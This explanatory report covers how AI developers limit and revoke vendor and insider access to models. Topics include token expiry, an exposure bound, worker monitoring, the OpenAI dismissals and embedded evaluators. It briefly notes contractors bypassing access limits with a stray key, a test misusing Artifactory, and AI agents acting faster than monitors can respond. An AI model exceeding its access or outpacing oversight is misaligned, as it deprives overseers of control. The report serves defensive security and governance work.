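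The contract should let the developer suspend any account without notice or penalty. It should also require the vendor to preserve the tester's laptop and shift records, answer security questions within a fixed time, and tell the developer before dismissing anyone. Opexus forgot to close one brother's account while dismissing him on a video call. That mistake is easier to make when the manager on the call and the account administrator work for different companies. A fair contract would also keep the tester on full pay during a suspension, since most suspended testers will turn out to be innocent.

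Suppose the security contact replies that nobody assigned the hospital work, and the developer decides to revoke the tester's access. Closing the account may not end that access immediately. When a tester logs in, the laptop receives a session token, a string of characters that the endpoint accepts as proof of the login. Many services check only the token's digital signature and expiry time, not whether the account still exists. This is fast and keeps the service running if the login system fails. But if a token issued at 09:00 lasts eight hours, it works until 17:00 even if the developer closes the account at 09:30. A 15-minute token would stop working by 09:45. The laptop would need 32 of these tokens to cover an eight-hour day, but software can renew them without the tester noticing.

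API keys can last much longer. A key often belongs to a project rather than the person who created it, so that programs keep running when an engineer leaves. Closing the engineer's account leaves the key working. The engineer may also have started a job that runs overnight, or know a shared password. The developer has to find and cancel every key the account created or could read, stop any running jobs and change the shared passwords.

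Evaluators' keys can be stolen too. METR, the AI safety organisation that examined the Hugging Face attack, reported in 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its API keys and later probed its public-facing systems. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. The key was for public models, so it gave the attackers little they couldn't have bought.

Sometimes a company delays cutting access on purpose, because a suspect who doesn't know they are being watched may produce more evidence. In the OpenAI recorder case, the criminal complaint says the device was installed on about 28 September and discovered on about 30 September, according to Freedom Bunker's *OpenAI Says Employee Planted “Sophisticated” Recording Device In Office* (2026). Geo News (2026) reports that the engineer entered the conference room on 5 October, where a new camera filmed him, and that the FBI arrested him on 9 October.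 OpenAI said its models had helped identify him, but nobody outside the company has confirmed this. Waiting seems to have strengthened the case, but it also left the suspect with access to the building for at least five more days. A developer can accept this risk with a tester limited to 450 prompts a day, but not with someone who can copy model weights.

### How much can happen before access ends

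A simple bound covers the whole sequence:

exposure ≤ permitted rate × (time to detect + time to decide + time to revoke)

Exposure is the most that someone can do with a credential between the first misuse and the end of access. It equals the number of days in that period multiplied by the permitted rate, which is the most the system lets the credential do in a day. In the hypothetical scope, each tester can send at most 450 prompts a day. If access ends 14 days after the first misuse, as reportedly happened with Mythos Preview, one account allows at most 14 × 450 = 6,300 prompts.

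A shared key with only a team limit of 12,000 prompts a day allows up to 168,000 in the same time, nearly 27 times as many. If nobody notices the misuse, it can continue until the expiry date. The contract lasts 40 calendar days, from the Monday of week one to the Friday of week six.

| Credential | Daily limit | Most prompts in 14 days | Most prompts in 40 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| One tester's own account | 450 | 6,300 | 18,000 |
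| Shared key with a team limit | 12,000 | 168,000 | 480,000 |

A thief with the shared key would probably get fewer than 168,000 prompts, because the honest testers would be using most of the allowance. The testers might hit the limit and complain, which would be a crude alarm. But the log doesn't separate the thief's prompts from the testers', so an investigator would have to treat all 168,000 as suspect.

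The bound also helps a developer decide what to speed up. Suppose detection takes 13 of the 14 days, and the decision and the revocation take 12 hours each. Cutting revocation to one hour would lower the bound by about 206 prompts, or 3%. Halving detection would lower it by 2,925.

Decision time matters more for access to large files. At one gigabit per second, a thief could copy 225 gigabytes in the 30 minutes it takes to reach a manager, nearly a quarter of a one-terabyte model. The developer would need an automatic block or a much slower connection. Carlucci and colleagues similarly conclude that AI agents can act so quickly that even a 30-minute monitoring delay may make an otherwise valid control ineffective.

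The calculation counts prompts, not harm, and an attacker may want only one answer. It covers one credential, so a person with three keys can do three times as much. Revocation can't retrieve answers that someone has already copied.

### What monitoring costs the workers

Shortening detection time usually means watching people more closely, and many of these people are contract staff who earn far less than the developer's engineers. A managed laptop may record a tester's every prompt, login and copied file. The records can also show things unrelated to security, such as long breaks, a message about an illness or a conversation about joining a union. A vendor that receives the records for security may be tempted to use them to set quotas.

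Honest people will also come under suspicion. If a detector wrongly flags 1% of harmless worker-days and the errors are independent, someone who works 250 days in a year has a 92% chance of at least one false alert. If the false-alert rate is 0.01%, the chance falls to about 2.5%. An employee can usually explain in person, but a contractor in another country may find that their account has stopped working and the vendor has hired a replacement.

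The law limits some of this monitoring. In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation requires employers to have a lawful basis for monitoring, to collect no more than they need and to tell staff about it. Workers' consent is rarely enough, because few people feel free to refuse their employer. The regulation also restricts fully automated decisions with serious effects, so a developer shouldn't end a tester's contract because of a detector's alert without human review. In Germany, a company's elected works council has to agree before the employer introduces technology that can monitor staff. US law is generally looser, though New York requires private employers to give new staff written notice if they monitor email or internet use.

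The vendor, as the employer, usually has to follow the law where its staff work. A developer in California therefore can't assume it may monitor testers in Berlin as it monitors its own employees. It can reduce the legal risk and intrude less on testers by checking the device, time and access grant first, and reading what people wrote only when one of these looks wrong.

Better pay could also help, because a bribe like the $200 a picture alleged in the Coinbase case tempts a badly paid worker more than a well-paid one, though higher pay wouldn't stop a spy.

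### The dismissals at OpenAI

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Although they were employees rather than vendor staff, the dispute concerns both access and contact with outside evaluators. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* that, in its first statement, the company accused them of violating policies on "accessing and handling sensitive company information". The word "accessing" suggests that access records may have played a part.

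The published evidence doesn't settle whether they did. *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal report carried by Hindustan Times, says OpenAI was investigating a leak about the design of its models. Security staff asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones and found that some had turned on disappearing messages in Signal, an encrypted chat app. The report describes no access logs. OpenAI said Signal was not an approved channel, but that using it was not the only reason for the dismissals.

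Wang said the company told her it was firing her for repeatedly accessing an executive's email. By her account, she had asked OpenAI to remove this access nearly a year earlier, and it never did. She then opened a sensitive email by mistake and reported it immediately. OpenAI's spokeswoman said the access itself was not a problem. The company may have based "repeatedly" on a log or on Wang's own report, so the role of access records in the dismissals remains unknown.

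If Wang's account is accurate, the excess privilege harmed the person who held it, because an employee without access to the executive's mail could not have opened it by accident.

OpenAI says it did not dismiss anyone for raising safety concerns. In a 9 October statement quoted in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, the company claimed that the investigation had found more than the researchers' open letter described, but didn't explain what. All three researchers deny sharing confidential information outside the company. According to Global News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, Korbak said that OpenAI objected to how he had communicated with METR, although "talking to METR" was his job.

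Either way, the case may make other staff more cautious. Wang worries that employees "will be too afraid to tell the auditors what's really going on", according to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*. Korbak wants companies to write clear rules for how staff may talk to auditors. Such rules would also help investigators tell an approved conversation from a leak.

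### The argument for relying on the controls

A developer that trusts least privilege, telemetry and behavioural monitoring to stop misuse by vendors is relying on five premises:

1. The scope fits the job.
2. Systems enforce the scope.
3. Misuse leaves a record that points to a person.
4. The record stands out at a false positive rate the developer can afford.
5. Someone acts on it in time.

If each premise held 90% of the time and they failed independently, all five would hold only 59% of the time.

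Even a scope that fits a red-teamer's job perfectly can allow almost any misuse of the model being tested, because misuse needs the same permission as the work. The scope can still be useful because it blocks access to other models, sets the permitted rate in the exposure bound, and ends access on a known date.

Anthropic's labelling contractors reportedly used a stray key to get round the limits on their access, which is the best evidence against the premise that systems enforce the scope. A developer can test enforcement directly by trying each of the 40 testers' keys on five forbidden models. This takes 200 requests, which a script can make every night. The test covers only keys the developer knows about, so somebody also has to search code and shared folders for others.

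Some misuse never touches the developer's systems, such as copying a file from the vendor's own server or repeating a secret in conversation. Defenders of the controls can answer that most misuse has to pass through those systems first. That is a fairly sound assumption for model endpoints if each person has their own account, but a poor one for data the developer has already sent to a vendor.

The assumption that misuse stands out is weakest for testers, whose misuse can look exactly like their job. Even Google's system missed most of its volunteers, who had strayed outside their normal work. Monitoring can catch people who leave their scope more reliably than those who stay within it, because requests that no grant covers and uses of a decoy key do stand out.

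People may not act on even a good alert. In June 2026, for example, OpenAI's on-call staff saw no need to stop the test that was misusing Artifactory. Commercial pressure makes it harder to stop work. Will DePue, a researcher who left OpenAI in April, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security", according to NDTV's *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years*. OpenAI replied that it invests heavily in its security programme.

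A developer can automate some of these decisions so that tired people don't have to make them. For example, the system could suspend an account when someone uses a decoy key, and a person could review the suspension the next morning. The developer can also rehearse its response by planting a fake alert on a Saturday night and timing how long the test key keeps working, which would give it a measured figure for the exposure bound.

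Three premises are enough to limit the damage: the scope fits, systems enforce it, and access expires. Together they hold one tester's account to 18,000 prompts, even if nobody reads the logs. The other three premises determine whether access ends earlier. Misuse of 18,000 prompts may be tolerable for an ordinary model, but a hundred might be too many for one that writes working attack programs. People disagree over what to do next about access to models like this.

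### Running the controls better

The least disruptive answer is to keep the present arrangements and run them properly. Much of the work is dull, such as closing old accounts, replacing shared keys and staffing the night shift. According to NDTV, an OpenAI executive reassigned a quarter of the company's production engineers to security infrastructure in August 2026. DiMolfetta and Croxton report in *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI's insider threat problem* (2026) that, after the recorder case, researchers called for tighter limits on what AI companies' own employees can access.

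Outsiders currently have little way of knowing whether a developer has improved. Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, propose regular reports on the risks from models that a company uses internally, including misuse by employees and contractors with privileged access. They organise the evidence on insiders under three headings:

| Heading | What the developer would report |
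|---|---|
| Means | How much more harm someone could do with the internal model than with public ones, and how easily its safeguards fail |
| Motive | How the company vets people, and its records of security violations |
| Opportunity | How many people have each level of access, and how the company logs, monitors and prevents misuse |

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act already require developers to describe their plans for managing catastrophic risks from internal use, and to report on those risks every three months or on another reasonable schedule. Neither law sets a minimum standard for these plans. Companies that sign the EU's code of practice are expected to protect against insider threats.

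Delaney and colleagues recommend sending the insider section to regulators as a confidential annex, because details of the defences could guide a malicious insider. This is sensible, but the public would have to trust the regulator's reading of figures the company compiled itself. Three months between reports is also a long time for vendor access, since a six-week contract could start and finish within it. To cover such contracts, developers could list every vendor project since the last report, with its number of accounts and the longest time any account stayed open after its owner left.

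### Bringing vendors into the developer's environment

If vendors work on the developer's machines, the developer no longer depends on the vendor's defences or its willingness to share logs. OpenAI did this in the summer of 2026, when the evaluators METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher. The researchers could access internal code and documents and speak to some technical staff. They had escorts on site and used OpenAI's devices, which never left the premises, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*.

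Escorting two people for three weeks is manageable, but escorting 40 testers would be expensive, and escorting thousands of annotators in several countries would be impractical. A cheaper alternative is to give vendor staff a remote desktop, which keeps the files and programs on the developer's computers and shows the worker only an image of the screen. This prevents ordinary copying, but workers can still photograph the screen.

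Working inside the developer's environment also weakens an evaluator's independence, because the developer can record every document the evaluator opens and infer what the evaluator suspects. Physical access carries risks too. The engineer accused of planting the recorder at OpenAI was an employee with a legitimate reason to be in the building.

### Withholding the most sensitive access

A stricter position is that a developer shouldn't give people access to systems it doesn't claim to protect from them. In its risk reports, Anthropic doesn't claim to protect against sophisticated insiders, who probably include many outside security testers.

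The argument is strongest for model weights, which very few vendors need to hold. It is weaker for model versions with the safeguards off, because some testers need those versions to do their job.

Employees still have access when vendors are refused it. According to NDTV, five people familiar with OpenAI's practices told reporters that anyone there with access to the code could see the technical details of many projects. If that is right, refusing an outside tester would remove one person from a very large group. The refusal also harms the public, because outsiders then know less about a dangerous model.

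### Widening access, and the embedded evaluators

The opposite view is that tight scopes are themselves a danger, because they let a developer decide what its critics can see. The industry moved some way towards this view in September 2026, when Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for independent evaluators inside AI companies with access like that of employees. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* that Anthropic would make the arrangement permanent. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called it a great idea and wrote "we will do the same", according to Prothom Alo's *Anthropic CEO urges AI companies to slow model development*.

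Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help attackers or competitors. Anthropic therefore wants evaluators to see the material, so that they understand its systems about as well as it does, and to publish their conclusions.

Six METR employees now have Anthropic hardware, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of Anthropic's risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Their access is broad but defined. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture, and Anthropic's employees may not tell them about architecture either. The restriction makes sense. The exposure bound is a poor guide to this kind of access, because one document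 about a model's design could be worth more to a competitor than thousands of prompts.

OpenAI has moved more cautiously. On 16 November it signed agreements with four outside assessors. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the agreements as useful but argued that they fall short of Altman's pledge. Mowshowitz adds that OpenAI presented them as fulfilling the White House accord and didn't mention the pledge. Transluce, one of the assessors, agrees about the gap, and its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the nonprofit's access as "not comparable" to an employee's. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow the pilot with broader access in early 2027, but they have not settled the details.

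| | METR at Anthropic | METR and Redwood Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period | From October 2026 | 21 July to 11 August 2026 | Six weeks from early December 2026 |
| Access | Similar to the risk assessment teams | Internal code, documents and some technical staff | A handful of models, plus selected evaluations, transcripts and safety documents |
| Main limits | No customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture | Escorts, and devices that stayed on site | OpenAI approves the staff and any request for more access |
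| Publication | No veto by Anthropic, and METR can publicly dispute redactions | A broad summary, with redactions that the evaluators couldn't disclose on their own | Nothing on internal-only models, and OpenAI can request other redactions |

Transluce will publish what access it asked for, what OpenAI approved or refused, and how this affected its conclusions, so readers can judge whether OpenAI set the scope to protect secrets or to avoid awkward findings. The unredacted report will go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, whose members are outside the management and will see the findings despite the restrictions on publication.

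Wider access raises the risk of leaks. The Straits Times reports that AI companies fear an evaluator could carry secrets to a competitor. But the small number of people involved makes the risk easier to manage. A developer can vet six named people, issue them company laptops and examine each alert about them properly, which it can't do for thousands of annotators.

Having only six evaluators also limits what they can find. Anthropic compared the arrangement to the inspectors that regulators place inside large banks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs objected that banks get whole teams of examiners, and that six people would spend most of their time just keeping up with the documents. He still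 preferred the arrangement to having none.

Anthropic is also building a way for evaluators to gain more access over time. In the lowest of its three tiers, evaluators carry out narrow investigations and need permission to publish. In the middle tier, they receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they can challenge in public. METR is the only evaluator in the top tier. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in the lowest tier and is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access after that review. This lets Anthropic see how an outside group handles limited access before granting more, but it also means that the company under review decides which of its reviewers advance.
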